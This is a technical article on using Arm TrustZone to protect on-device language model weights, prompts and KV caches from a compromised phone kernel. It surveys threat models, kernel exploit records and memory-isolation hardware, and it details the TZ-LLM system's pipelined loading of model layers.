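# Protecting on-device language models from a compromised phone kernel with Arm TrustZone

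## What a compromised kernel can take, and how TrustZone divides a phone

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one short piece at a time. Until recently nearly all LLMs ran in data centers, but small ones now run on phones. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, cites Google's Gemma 4, whose E2B and E4B variants target end-user devices. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama, Phi-4 and Qwen3 among other families that include models small enough for phones. A local model answers without a network connection, and personal data need not leave the phone. But the model and everything the user tells it sit in the phone's memory. The operating system's kernel, the program that controls all the others, can read almost any of that memory, and so can an attacker who takes over the kernel.

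Arm TrustZone is a hardware feature of most phone chips that prevents the kernel from accessing some memory and devices. Phone makers use it for small jobs such as managing cryptographic keys, but an LLM needs gigabytes of memory. To run at a tolerable speed, it also needs the neural processing unit (NPU), the chip's accelerator for neural networks, which ordinary apps use too. Researchers have tried four main ways to protect a model despite these demands: enlarging TrustZone's secure memory on demand, letting the kernel continue to allocate memory that it cannot read, running the model in a protected virtual machine, and shielding only part of the model.

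### What there is to steal

An LLM's *weights* are the billions of numbers set by training. Anyone who has them and a short description of the network's structure has the model. A company that sells a model wants to keep its weights secret because a rival with a copy gets the model for nothing, while developing it may cost millions of dollars, as *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues) points out that a leaked model can also reveal information about its training data. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey of model theft, observes that a thief who can inspect the weights finds it easier to craft inputs that fool the model. This matters a good deal if the model checks faces.

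User data is the model's input and output. Wu and colleagues mention chat history and the contents of the screen. An assistant that gathers context before it answers may put extracts from several apps into one region of memory, which makes that region especially valuable to an attacker. The phone's user is the one who wants this data kept secret.

Protecting model weights and protecting user data imply different attackers. The phone's owner may be the one trying to steal the weights. Wang and colleagues consider a curious user, or a malicious app, that breaks the operating system to copy the model. An owner has the device, can take as long as necessary, and may disable its protections on purpose. An attacker who wants the owner's data has to get in from outside. Huang and colleagues draw a similar line when they judge how practical an attack is. They consider it realistic for attackers to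 watch a model execute on a phone they own and have instrumented, but treat doing so on somebody else's phone as a much stronger assumption.

User data needs protection whichever model a phone runs, but the weights need it only if they are secret. Gemma, Llama, Phi-4 and Qwen3 are free downloads, so nobody needs to break into a phone to get them. For those models, the only secret weights belong to private fine-tunes, which are copies that a company has trained further on its own data. Wu and colleagues expect many of these, since small models do well at narrow tasks such as financial analysis once someone has tuned them. The prototypes ran on public weights. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B, among others, as stand-ins for proprietary models of similar size.

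### One request, from storage to screen

Suppose a user asks the phone's assistant to draft a reply to a message, and the assistant runs a model with eight billion weights.

The model begins as a file in flash storage. Its size depends on *quantization*, storing each weight with fewer bits than training used. At 16 bits a weight, eight billion weights take 16 GB, more than most phones could spare. At 8 bits they take about 8 GB, and at 4 bits about 4 GB, with some loss of accuracy. A careful vendor encrypts this file so someone who copies it from storage can't read the weights.

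To run the model, software reads the file into main memory and decrypts it. The weights then stay in memory as plaintext for as long as the model is loaded.

Next the assistant assembles the prompt from the user's instruction, the message that needs an answer, and perhaps earlier messages in the thread. It splits this text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The model then works in two phases. In *prefill*, it processes all the prompt's tokens together. In *decode*, it produces the answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next.

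Prefill does a great deal of arithmetic on many tokens at once, which suits an accelerator. Decode reads the weights again for every token, so memory speed tends to limit it. On a Rockchip development board, Wang and colleagues found that the NPU ran Llama-3-8B prefill 12.5 times faster than the ordinary processor cores, but decode only 1.3 times faster. The user first notices the *time to first token* (TTFT), the delay between sending the prompt and seeing any output. TTFT is mostly prefill if the weights are already in memory; otherwise it also includes reading and decrypting several gigabytes of them.

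During both phases the model fills a *KV cache*. For every token, each layer of the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the cache stores so that they don't have to be recomputed for later tokens. In Llama 3 8B, each token adds a key and a value in each of 32 layers, for each of eight parallel channels, with 128 numbers apiece, which makes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers. At two bytes a number, that is 128 KB per token, or about 1 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Although the cache doesn't store the text itself, its contents are determined by the text and the weights, so an attacker who has the weights can test guesses at the words against the stored numbers. Anyone can get the weights of an openly downloadable model, so the KV cache needs the same protection as the prompt.

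Finally, the model's output goes back to the assistant and onto the screen. So the weights are encrypted only in storage, and on an ordinary phone the prompt, the KV cache, the *activations* (the intermediate results inside the network) and the answer are unencrypted in memory the whole time.

### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Ordinary multiplication does not work on encrypted weights, so on a normal phone the app first decrypts them in memory that the kernel gave it. The kernel also maintains the page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to locations in physical memory. An attacker who controls the kernel can add an entry that points to the app's memory and copy out the decrypted weights, and the app cannot detect this.

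Keeping the decryption key inside TrustZone doesn't protect the weights if they are decrypted into ordinary memory, where an attacker can take them without the key. According to Nayan and colleagues, everyone who attacks on-device models assumes that a plaintext copy must eventually reach memory for the app to use it, however many layers of encryption the vendor applies.

Homomorphic encryption could in principle remove the need for plaintext, because it lets a computer calculate on data that stay encrypted throughout. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the proposed defenses, along with the usual objection that it requires a great deal of computation. For a phone that already struggles to run the model in plaintext, the realistic option is to keep the plaintext and restrict access to it.

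### What studies of real apps found

Studies of how well app developers protect their models have mostly covered the small vision models of a few years ago. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the device. To detect encryption, they measured how random each model file looked, since well-encrypted data look almost perfectly random. In 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%), the models were unencrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them.

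For apps that encrypted their models, the team ran the app on a phone, waited for it to load its model, and searched memory for the decrypted copy. This worked for 66% of them. Some vendors had encrypted the model several times or encrypted the code as well, but the plaintext model still appeared in memory. App makers often license the same model from a common supplier, so the team's recovery of 18 distinct models affected 347 apps.

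Other studies also found many unprotected models, though the proportions vary. Nayan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Xu and colleagues, who extracted 211 models from 16,500 Google Play apps and found that only 19.2% of the models were encrypted. Nayan and colleagues also break down Sun and colleagues' result by app store, with the unprotected share ranging from 34% to 76%. *DEMISTIFY* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) automated both the theft and the reuse of models, and according to *NeuroDeX* (2025), the tool got 82.73% of the models to run.

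None of these figures describes an LLM, and the older ones describe apps that have surely changed. Huang and colleagues caution that a custom encryption scheme or an unusual software framework can make it hard to find a complete, usable model in memory. Sun and colleagues, however, deliberately used simple tools and regarded their result as a lower bound. An attacker with full kernel privileges can do everything their tools did and more. Size also seems unlikely to protect an LLM for long, because most phone models use a handful of public frameworks with well-documented memory layouts.

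Many researchers have worked on defenses against model theft. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that about half of the proposed defenses address stolen intellectual property, while roughly a quarter of the attacks involve it. But app makers have not adopted the existing TrustZone solutions, according to Moon and colleagues, who blame the limits of TrustZone itself.

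### How phone kernels fall

All of this would matter less if kernels were hard to compromise. The record of actual attacks is better evidence that they are not than the usual argument, which starts from the size of the code. Wu and colleagues cite 40 million lines of code in Linux, on which Android relies, and 9,756 published vulnerabilities. Those totals overstate the exposure of any one phone because it runs only part of that code.

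In January 2026 Google Project Zero (2026), a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, described how it had taken over the kernel of a Pixel 9 without any action by the user. The team used two defects, one in an audio decoder and one in a driver, the part of the kernel that operates a particular piece of hardware. Strangers could reach the decoder because the messaging app transcribes incoming voice messages before anyone opens them. After some weeks of preparation, the team found each defect in under two days. It estimated that exploiting them took about eight person-weeks for the decoder and three weeks for the driver. A fix for the driver reached phones on January 6, 2026, more than six months after the defect was reported.

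The same team then examined the Pixel 10. In May 2026, Google Project Zero (2026) reported that it had spent two hours reading another driver's code and found a flaw that let an attacker read and overwrite the kernel. The team wrote a full exploit in less than a day. Google patched the flaw after 71 days, which the team considered fast.

Those researchers worked with the vendor's knowledge, but attackers do the same thing for money. According to Google Project Zero, Google's threat analysts have caught attackers using 16 different Android driver flaws since 2023. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) recorded 15 zero-days in mobile operating systems during 2025, up from 9 in 2024. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists. The rise is partly an artifact of counting, since several of the 2025 attacks combined three or more flaws, each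 counted separately. Across all kinds of system, the analysts for the first time attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware companies than to state espionage groups, so a customer with money no longer needs much skill. One attack on Android began in the Chrome browser and ended with a flaw in the Linux kernel's timers.

Flaws are still appearing as often in 2026. Google's March update fixed 129, including seven critical ones in kernel components that let an attacker gain privileges, according to The Hacker News' *Google Confirms CVE-2026-21385 in Qualcomm Android Component Exploited* (2026). It also fixed a Qualcomm graphics flaw that was already being exploited. The flaw affected more than 200 chip models, according to Computer Weekly's *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack*, and phone makers and carriers decide when the fix arrives. Many phones never get it, because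 43.6% of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive security fixes, as Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* reported in November 2026.

iPhones are not exempt. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an attack kit with five complete routes into iPhones running iOS 13 to 17.2.1, and Security Affairs' *Google uncovers Coruna iOS Exploit Kit targeting iOS 13–17.2.1* mentions reusable modules for defeating kernel protections.

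None of these reports describes the theft of an LLM's weights or KV cache. Spyware customers want messages, photos and locations, which they can currently get more directly. But one case suggests that an AI service with broad access to personal data is an attractive target. Charrier and colleagues analyzed malicious images aimed at a Samsung service that scans a phone's pictures to supply AI features to other apps. A single flaw in the service's image parser let the attackers access every image and video in the phone's shared media store without compromising the kernel. An assistant built on an LLM would have even broader access to personal data.

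### Privilege levels and the two worlds

Arm processors run software at four privilege levels, called *exception levels*. Apps run at EL0, the kernel at EL1, a *hypervisor* (the software that runs virtual machines) at EL2, and a small piece of firmware called the *secure monitor* at EL3. Each level can restrict what the levels below it may do. An attacker who has compromised the kernel controls EL1 and, through it, every app at EL0.

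TrustZone also splits the machine into a *normal world*, where Android and its apps run, and a *secure world*, where a small trusted operating system runs a few *trusted applications* (TAs). Many papers call the normal world the rich execution environment (REE). The secure world is one kind of *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a general term for an environment that protects code and data even if the main operating system is compromised. Each world has its own EL0 and EL1. Each can also have its own EL2, although Moon and colleagues note that chips before Armv8.4-A have no EL2 in the secure world. EL3 belongs to the secure world.

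Secure-world software can access all of the phone's memory and devices, while normal-world software cannot access anything marked secure. A normal-world kernel at EL1 therefore has no control over a TA running at EL0 in the secure world, even though EL1 is nominally the higher privilege level.

A processor core is in one world at a time. To switch worlds, the kernel executes a *secure monitor call* (`smc`) instruction. The core jumps to the monitor at EL3, which saves the state of one world, restores the state of the other and lets the core continue there. Apps cannot execute this instruction and have to ask the kernel to do it, so a compromised kernel can drop, delay or alter any request that an ordinary app sends to a TA.

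Several pieces of hardware enforce the split.

The *TrustZone address space controller* (TZASC) controls access to memory. Every read or write that leaves a core carries a mark showing which world it came from, and the TZASC checks that mark and the physical address against a short list of secure regions. A compromised kernel can edit its page tables to point into one of those regions, but the TZASC checks each access after address translation and rejects the kernel's read because it carries a normal-world mark.

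The TZASC's weakness for LLMs is that it supports only a few memory regions. Wang and colleagues put the number at eight, and each region must be contiguous in physical memory. An 8 GB model occupies about two million 4 KB pages, the unit in which a kernel normally allocates memory. On a busy phone the free pages are scattered, and gathering them into one block takes seconds.

TrustZone also restricts access to devices. Software operates a device by reading and writing its control registers, which appear to the processor as memory addresses. The *TrustZone protection controller* (TZPC) blocks normal-world cores from the registers of any device marked secure. Many devices can also read and write main memory without going through the processor, which is called *direct memory access* (DMA). The TZASC filters these accesses too, so only secure devices can reach secure memory. Phones ship with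 the NPU set up as a normal-world device, so it cannot read weights stored in secure memory.

Devices raise an interrupt to signal that they have finished a job. An extension to the chip's interrupt controller sends interrupts from secure devices to the trusted operating system instead of the normal kernel, so a compromised kernel does not receive them.

*Secure boot* starts from code that the manufacturer has fixed in the chip. That code checks the digital signature on the first piece of software it loads, that software checks the next, and so on. This prevents an attacker from replacing the secure monitor or the trusted operating system with a modified version. But secure boot checks software only when it loads, so it doesn't stop an attacker from later exploiting a flaw in properly signed code.

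### Hiding memory one page at a time

Arm's support for virtual machines can also hide memory from a kernel, and in much smaller blocks than TrustZone can.

When a hypervisor is active, the processor translates addresses in two stages. The kernel's page tables map a program's virtual address to what Arm calls an intermediate physical address, which the kernel treats as the physical address. A *stage-2 page table*, which the hypervisor controls at EL2, then maps that to the real physical address. If the hypervisor deletes a page's entry from the stage-2 table, any kernel access to that page faults at the second stage, regardless of what the kernel writes in its own tables.

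This works on single 4 KB pages anywhere in memory, without the limit of eight regions. Unlike the TZASC, though, it slows ordinary apps somewhat because of the extra translation, and the stage-2 table controls only memory accesses by the processor cores. A compromised kernel could use a device to copy a hidden page by DMA to memory the kernel can read.

To close that gap, the chip needs a *system memory management unit* (SMMU; other architectures say IOMMU), which translates and checks the addresses that devices use, much as page tables do for the cores. The kernel normally configures the SMMU, so any scheme that hides memory with stage-2 tables must take that control away from the kernel or at least inspect each change it makes. Wang and colleagues prefer the TZASC partly because this inspection takes time and adds code at the most privileged levels, where a mistake does the most damage.

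### The attacker that designers assume

The main designs assume mostly the same threat model. The phone boots cleanly, and the attacker later gains full control of the normal-world kernel. The attacker can then read and write all normal memory, change files in storage, and program any normal-world device to attempt DMA. The attacker can also mount an *Iago attack*, giving misleading answers to secure-world software that relies on the kernel for some service, to try to trick that software into leaking its secrets.

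However, the designs differ in what they protect. Wang and colleagues aim to keep the weights secret, and they also protect activations and the KV cache because these might help someone reconstruct the model. Wu and colleagues aim to protect the weights, input and output from both reading and tampering, but they concede that if an ordinary app sends the request, an attacker can take the text from that app instead. Moon and colleagues aim to protect the model. A system for "protecting on-device LLMs" may therefore not be designed to keep conversations private.

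Every design also has a *trusted computing base* (TCB), the hardware and code that must work correctly for the protection to hold. It always includes the chip and the secure monitor. Wang and colleagues add the trusted operating system, a small NPU driver and the TA that runs the model, but not other TAs. Moon and colleagues isolate the model with a hypervisor, and they have to trust both the hypervisor and the secure world because secure-world software can read the hypervisor's memory. TrustZone software has had flaws in the past, so trusting it carries some risk.

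The threat model usually excludes attacks such as denial of service and side channels. Denial of service is left out because a kernel gains no information by refusing to run the LLM. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers secrets from indirect traces such as timing or power use. Wang and colleagues say that separate countermeasures can deal with side channels, but the threat is real. Huang and colleagues describe one attack that worked out a model's architecture from a phone's power consumption, and another that also recovered weights, using traces in the processor's cache.

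Physical attacks are the third exclusion, because TrustZone does not encrypt memory. Someone who can tap the connection between the processor and its memory chips may read the weights as they pass. This gap is tolerable for user data, because a remote attacker has no access to the hardware, but harder to accept for weights, because the likely thief may be the person who bought the phone.

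## Why a language model does not fit the secure world as phones ship it

The simplest way to use TrustZone is to turn the whole inference program into a TA, load the model into secure memory and change nothing else. The TZASC then prevents a compromised kernel from accessing the weights, the activations and the KV cache. Wang et al. and Wu et al. both measured this design as a baseline for their own systems. With this design, an eight-billion-parameter model took almost three minutes to produce its first token on Wang et al.'s development board, which has 16 GB of memory.

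### Tens of megabytes against eight gigabytes

Phone makers give the secure world only enough memory for its usual small jobs. Moon and colleagues put the typical amount at 10 to 32 MB. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OP-TEE, an open-source trusted operating system popular with researchers, provides 16 MB. *DarkneTZ* (2020) gives about the same figure for small devices in general.

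Llama-3-8B at 8 bits has 7.9 GB of weights. With the KV cache, activations and other data for a 512-token prompt, Wang and colleagues counted 8.4 GB, at least 260 times what the secure world normally has. TinyLlama, with only 1.1 billion weights, is still too large, at 1 GB with 8-bit weights. Even small image classifiers don't fit. Xie and colleagues calculated that MobileNet, a network designed for phones, needs 133.1 MB.

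In practice, the TA has to keep the decrypted weights in secure memory at least until the answer is complete. Passing them through a small secure memory a piece at a time would be too slow. An earlier system called Trusted-DNN did this for image models, and Xie and colleagues note that it had to transfer the whole model again for every image. An LLM would have to do so for every token, because decode uses all the weights each time. Wang and colleagues needed 0.9 seconds to decrypt 8 GB, so decryption alone would add about four minutes to an answer of 270 tokens. That estimate assumes the encrypted weights stay in ordinary memory, so the phone would save no memory. Reading them from flash storage each time would add roughly another four seconds per token.

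### Reserving the memory or claiming it on demand

A phone could reserve the 8.4 GB when it boots, when one contiguous block is easy to find. The model could then stay loaded and start answering immediately. But ordinary apps could never use that memory, even when the assistant was idle.

Current smartphones have at most 24 GB of memory, according to Wang and colleagues, and many have less. Wu and colleagues found that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB was using 8.83 GB immediately after boot. Reserving 8.4 GB on that phone would leave 7.6 GB, which is less than the system uses before the user opens anything. Android could keep running by discarding some of the code and data it caches in spare memory, but the user would notice that apps that used to reopen instantly had to load from storage again.

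The alternative is to claim the memory when a question arrives and return it afterwards. Trusted software can do this by reprogramming the TZASC while the phone is running, and the naive designs that Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues measured rely on it. Moon and colleagues write that TrustZone requires a fixed division of memory, but that better describes how phones ship.

Claiming the memory is difficult because it must be contiguous. Linux provides contiguous memory through its *Contiguous Memory Allocator* (CMA). At boot, the kernel sets aside a large block of physical memory, which apps may use until something needs the whole block. Only pages that the kernel can move are allowed there. To empty the block, the kernel copies each occupied page to a free page elsewhere and updates the page table, which is slow when there are 8 GB to clear.

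The TA then has to read the encrypted model from storage and decrypt it. After the answer, the secure world wipes the memory and gives it back, so the next question requires another *cold start*, in which the TA loads and decrypts the model again. Wiping the memory also destroys the KV cache, so the model has to reprocess the earlier conversation to answer a follow-up question.

So the naive design either starves the other apps permanently or delays every answer.

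### Two measured cold starts

The two teams' boards each had eight processor cores, 16 GB of memory and an NPU rated at six trillion operations per second. Both teams ran a version of Llama with eight billion 8-bit weights.

| Step | Wang and colleagues, 512-token prompt | Wu and colleagues, 128-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inference software | 2.3 s | – |
| Allocate contiguous memory | up to 4.2 s | 6.4 s |
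| Read the model from storage | about 4.2 s | 3.3 s |
| Decrypt it | 0.9 s | 1.3 s |
| Prefill on the processor cores | 164 s | 30.1 s |

In Wang and colleagues' cold start, the inference software initializes itself, reads the model's description and sets up the component that splits text into tokens. The kernel then clears the contiguous block, and the TA loads and decrypts the weights. These steps take 11.6 seconds in total. The reading time in the table is that total minus the time for the other steps, and it fits the board's storage speed of about 2 GB per second. Prefill can start only after these steps, and it takes 164 seconds on the ordinary cores.

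Wu and colleagues measured 30.06 seconds for prefill on the processor and 1.94 seconds for the same model and prompt on the NPU in the normal world. Elsewhere they report 2.83 seconds for prefill with the NPU, which would still make the processor more than ten times slower.

Most of the gap between 164 and 30 seconds comes from prompt length, since prefill time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, and 512 is four times 128. The processor needed about 0.32 seconds per token in one test and 0.23 in the other. This remaining difference probably comes from the software, since Wang and colleagues adapted llama.cpp, a widely used open-source inference program, while Wu and colleagues wrote their own. The allocation times depend heavily on how full the memory was, so they are weak evidence of which system is better.

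Long conversations are impractical at either speed. If the secure world has wiped the KV cache, the processor would need at least half an hour to reprocess 8,000 tokens of history.

A usable design has to provide the NPU and also shorten or hide the start-up work. Prefill accounts for 93% of the wait in Wang and colleagues' test, and the NPU's 12.5-fold advantage would cut it from 164 seconds to about 13. The 11.6 seconds of start-up work would then make up nearly half the delay. Its share is larger still with the shorter prompt, because allocating, reading and decrypting take about 11 seconds on Wu and colleagues' board, several times longer than prefill on the NPU.

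Decode slows down much less. In Wang and colleagues' tests, their system, which can use the NPU from the secure world, decoded at most 23.2% faster than the naive design. Wu and colleagues found an average gain of 24% for theirs. A user of the naive design would wait a very long time for the first text to appear, and the rest would follow at a fairly normal pace.

These were development boards. A good phone has faster cores, but it also has a faster NPU. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a Qualcomm NPU ran LLM prefill 7.3 times faster than the best CPU version, so the gap is not limited to one cheap chip.

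### Why the NPU and most of the cores are out of reach

Phones leave the NPU in the normal world because ordinary apps need it to detect objects, recognize text and retouch photos. Assigning it permanently to the secure world would make it unavailable to those apps.

TrustZone's hardware allows software to move a device from one world to the other while the phone is running. The obstacle is the driver, which tracks the NPU's power, clock frequency and job queue. If the NPU moves to the other world, the driver there has to set it up again before it can do any work.

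A second NPU driver in the secure world would also add a lot of code that has to be trusted. Wang and colleagues estimate that the Linux driver for the Rockchip NPU and the parts of Linux it depends on come to more than 60,000 lines, while the basic trusted operating system in their prototype has 17,000. Moon and colleagues point out that trusted operating systems cannot run accelerator software built for Linux or Android without substantial changes, so a vendor cannot simply copy the existing driver across. Later designs share the NPU in several ways, but the naive design does not use it.

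A language model running as a trusted application (TA) may not even have full use of the processor, because it may be limited to one thread, or sequence of instructions, at a time. In a mailing list discussion, *Need help understanding high level design of OP-TEE Secure OS* (Blotsky, 2015), OP-TEE maintainer Jens Wiklander said that OP-TEE allows only one active thread per running instance of a TA because it follows the specifications of GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body. Wang and colleagues still described one thread per TA as the norm for traditional trusted operating systems in 2026.

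The rule matters little when a TA only signs a message or compares a fingerprint. But prefill consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which are easy to split across several cores, and a TA with one thread can use only one core at a time.

### Two memory managers that cannot see each other

Neither operating system has the information to decide when the model is worth keeping in memory, so a phone maker would struggle to escape the memory dilemma by keeping it loaded only at those times.

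Android's kernel tracks free memory. When an app needs more, the kernel selects what to discard based on what the user has been doing. Once 8 GB belong to the secure world, the kernel can't reclaim them, and it has no information about whether the next question will come in five seconds or tomorrow. The trusted operating system gets no signal when the user opens the camera and the kernel closes other apps to make room, so it has to follow a fixed rule.

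Wu and colleagues tested the obvious rules for when the secure world should release memory. When it kept 8 GB as a permanent cache, the throughput of PostgreSQL, a database program running in the normal world, fell from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. When it released its memory after every answer, the time to first token for a 128-token prompt rose by a factor of 2.54. Few people run PostgreSQL on a phone, so the 43% loss doesn't carry over to everyday apps, but they would also slow down if the data they keep using no longer fit in memory.

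Wu and colleagues also tried a compromise, keeping the weights in memory for a fixed time after each answer, but it didn't solve the problem. The time may run out just before the user's next question, or the weights may still occupy memory that another app badly needs. The choice is harder for assistants that divide a task among several specialized models, because the secure world must also predict which models will be needed.

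### Earlier systems that used only the processor

Researchers had been running whole neural networks inside TEEs for years before anyone tried it with an LLM on a phone. Wang and colleagues list six such systems, all of which protect the entire model and run only on the CPU. *DarkneTZ* instead put only some of the network's layers in the secure world. *Confidential Execution of Deep Learning Inference at the Untrusted Edge* (Islam, Zamani and colleagues, 2023) protected deep-learning inference within TrustZone.

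Xie and colleagues addressed the memory limit in Smart-Zone, a system they built on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small hobbyist computer. They added up the memory needed for a model's weights, its intermediate results and the trusted operating system, then enlarged OP-TEE's secure region to that size. They also enlarged the shared memory through which the weights enter the secure world, because a small buffer would require many separate transfers. The shared region could have overlapped the secure one and exposed its contents, so they configured the TZASC to apply the secure setting to any overlap.

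Standard machine-learning software was another obstacle. TensorFlow, one of the most popular frameworks, has about 3.2 million lines of code and depends on libraries that OP-TEE lacks. Xie and colleagues wrote their own small replacements, 3,365 lines in all, and changed only 32 lines of OP-TEE. With three lightweight image models, inference ran 3.13 times faster and used at least 66.5% less power than a secure-world version without the memory improvements. This comparison shows how much a shortage of secure memory slows inference and increases power use, but not whether protected inference is as fast as unprotected inference.

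Smart-Zone works because its models are small. MobileNet takes 133 MB, about an eighth of the Raspberry Pi's 1 GB, which is acceptable on a device that does little else. An LLM with eight billion weights would take half the memory of a 16 GB phone, where dozens of other apps also need space.

Several of the same researchers published a successor, SmartZone, in 2025. According to Wu and colleagues, it can run LLM inference in the secure world and gives the TA several threads, which removes the one-core limit. But they do not count it among the systems that have solved TrustZone's inflexible division of memory and devices, or the lack of coordination between the two memory managers.

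## First position: keep the whole model in TrustZone's secure memory and hide the loading time

TZ-LLM, a system by Wang and colleagues, keeps the naive design's protection but shortens its delays. It runs the whole inference program as a TA, keeps all the weights in memory that the TZASC protects, and takes that memory from the normal world only when a request arrives. The kernel still has to free gigabytes of contiguous memory, and the TA still has to read and decrypt the model, but most of this happens while the model is processing the prompt. TZ-LLM also lets the TA use the NPU through a small secure-world driver that works alongside the ordinary one. In tests on a development board, the first token arrived about four to eleven times sooner than with the naive design.

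### The case for contiguous memory

The TZASC enforces its regions in hardware, so once trusted software has set the boundaries, no software has to supervise the kernel. Stage-2 page tables would avoid the need for contiguous memory, but Wang and colleagues rejected them mainly because the extra address translation slows ordinary apps whenever the protection is on. Moving pages to make room for the model slows other apps too, but only while the model starts.

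Clearing memory also adds less delay than the naive cold start suggests, provided the system does it while loading the weights. Under heavy memory pressure, the kernel cleared contiguous memory at 1.9 GB per second, or 3.8 GB per second with four threads. The encrypted weights load from storage at 2 GB per second, so the kernel can clear memory about as fast as they arrive, and doing both at once adds little to the loading time. If the model can also start computing before all its weights have arrived, much of the loading overlaps with computation, which shortens the user's wait further.

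### Loading each layer just before it runs

An LLM uses its weights in a fixed order. The prompt's tokens pass through the layers in sequence, and each layer uses only its own weights. The inference program represents this work as a graph of *operators*, which are single steps such as a matrix multiplication, with arrows showing which steps need the results of others. Because the graph is the same for every prompt, the TA can use it to determine which weights come next and fetch them early.

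TZ-LLM extends the graph. Before each prefill computation that needs weights, it inserts three more operators, which gives four steps:

1. The kernel clears the next stretch of contiguous memory.
2. The storage device copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. The TA decrypts them.
4. The processor cores and the NPU compute with them.

Each layer must go through these steps in order, but different layers can be at different steps at the same time. While the NPU computes layer 5, a core may be decrypting layer 6, the storage device reading layer 7, and the kernel clearing memory for layer 8.

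By a rough estimate, the NPU has to wait only for the first layer's weights. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so its 8 GB of weights come to about 250 MB per layer. At the speeds in the naive cold start, clearing memory for one layer takes about 0.13 seconds, reading it takes another 0.13 and decrypting it takes 0.03, for a total of about 0.29 seconds. Prefill of a 512-token prompt takes about 13 seconds on the NPU, or 0.4 seconds per layer, so each later layer can be loaded while the NPU is still processing the one before it.

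A 32-token prompt needs a sixteenth of the arithmetic. The NPU would finish each layer in a few hundredths of a second, then wait for storage to deliver the next one. Overlapping loading with computation can't bring the total wait below the time needed to read the file, which is about four seconds.

### What a core should do next

The storage device and the NPU each do one kind of work, which is best done in layer order. The processor cores are harder to schedule because they clear memory, decrypt weights, and perform parts of the computation, such as self-attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. If the cores are clearing memory for layer 20 when layer 3's self-attention is ready to run, the NPU may sit idle until they finish, a gap engineers call a *bubble*.

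In TZ-LLM, the cores run any computation that is ready. If none is ready, they do the clearing or decryption job for the earliest computation still waiting for its weights.

This rule isn't ideal when storage is the bottleneck. In that case, the cores should clear memory first, so that the storage device always has somewhere to put the next weights. Wang and colleagues chose the rule because they found that the bottleneck was usually the cores or the computation as a whole.

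Priorities alone leave some bubbles, because a computation can become ready just after a core has started clearing a large block. TZ-LLM therefore divides clearing and decryption into small pieces, and after each piece the core checks for more urgent work and can interrupt the task to do it. In tests with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B, the pipeline without these interruptions reduced TTFT by up to 31.7% compared with doing the steps one after another, and adding the interruptions reduced it by up to another 16.2%.

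### The shortest possible wait

However well a scheduler orders the work, each piece of hardware still has to do its share. This gives a lower bound on the time to first token:

TTFT ≥ max(*reading*, *clearing* + *decryption* + *CPU computation*, *CPU computation* + *NPU computation*)

The first term is the total time the storage device spends reading weights. The second is the total work for the processor cores. The third adds the computation on the cores to the computation on the NPU, because each operator needs the results of earlier ones and the two mostly have to take turns on a single prompt. The largest of the three terms is the shortest time in which any schedule could finish.

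Wang and colleagues compared TZ-LLM with this bound for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B at prompt lengths up to about 500 tokens. They kept 20% of the weights in memory beforehand to remove the initial wait for the first layer, which no scheduling rule can affect. When other software occupied much of the memory, the time to first token exceeded the bound by 0.01% to 9.9%. Without that load, clearing memory was quick, so reading from storage was more often the bottleneck. Their rule handles this case worst, but the largest gap rose only to 10.4%.

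A better scheduler could therefore save at most about a tenth of the wait. But the bound treats the time for clearing and decryption as fixed, so a system can be very close to it and still be much slower than one that doesn't do that work. A comparison with an unprotected system is needed to show whether TZ-LLM hides the time that protection adds.

### Keeping the protected region in one piece

The pipeline can't hide the wait for the first layer, because there is no earlier computation to overlap with its loading. TZ-LLM avoids this wait by keeping some decrypted weights in secure memory after an answer. The earliest layers are the most useful to keep, because the next request can start on them immediately while the later layers load.

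This choice also solves the contiguity problem. TZ-LLM loads the layers from first to last, placing each one next to the one before, and releases them from last to first when the normal world needs memory back. The protected region therefore has a fixed start and a movable end, and it stays in one unbroken block. If the TA could free layers in any order, it would leave holes, and the trusted operating system would have to move gigabytes of weights to close them.

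The trusted operating system needs to offer the TA only three operations:

- `extend_allocated` asks the kernel to clear more memory at the end of the region. The trusted operating system checks that the new block really is adjacent to the old one.
- `extend_protected` moves the TZASC boundary to take in the new block, and makes it available to the TA.
- `shrink` wipes memory at the end of the region, moves the boundary back and returns the memory to the kernel.

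TZ-LLM obtains memory and protects it in separate operations because the kernel runs the file system, and neither the kernel nor an ordinary storage device can write to secure memory. The usual workaround is to read the file into a temporary buffer in normal memory and have the TA copy it to secure memory, which uses more memory and time. TZ-LLM instead has the storage device write the encrypted weights directly to their final location while that memory is still unprotected. The TA decrypts the weights in place only after TZ-LLM has called `extend_protected` to protect the memory.

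A compromised kernel can read the block before the boundary moves, but it gets only ciphertext it could have copied from storage anyway. It could also alter the block, so the TA verifies checksums.

A second protected region holds everything else. The activations and other buffers go first because their sizes are fixed, and the KV cache goes last because it grows with each new token. TZ-LLM releases the whole KV cache once the answer is complete. This keeps memory management simple, but as in the naive design, each follow-up question requires reprocessing the conversation so far. Even with the NPU, which takes about 13 seconds per 512 tokens, reprocessing 8,000 tokens would take more than three minutes.

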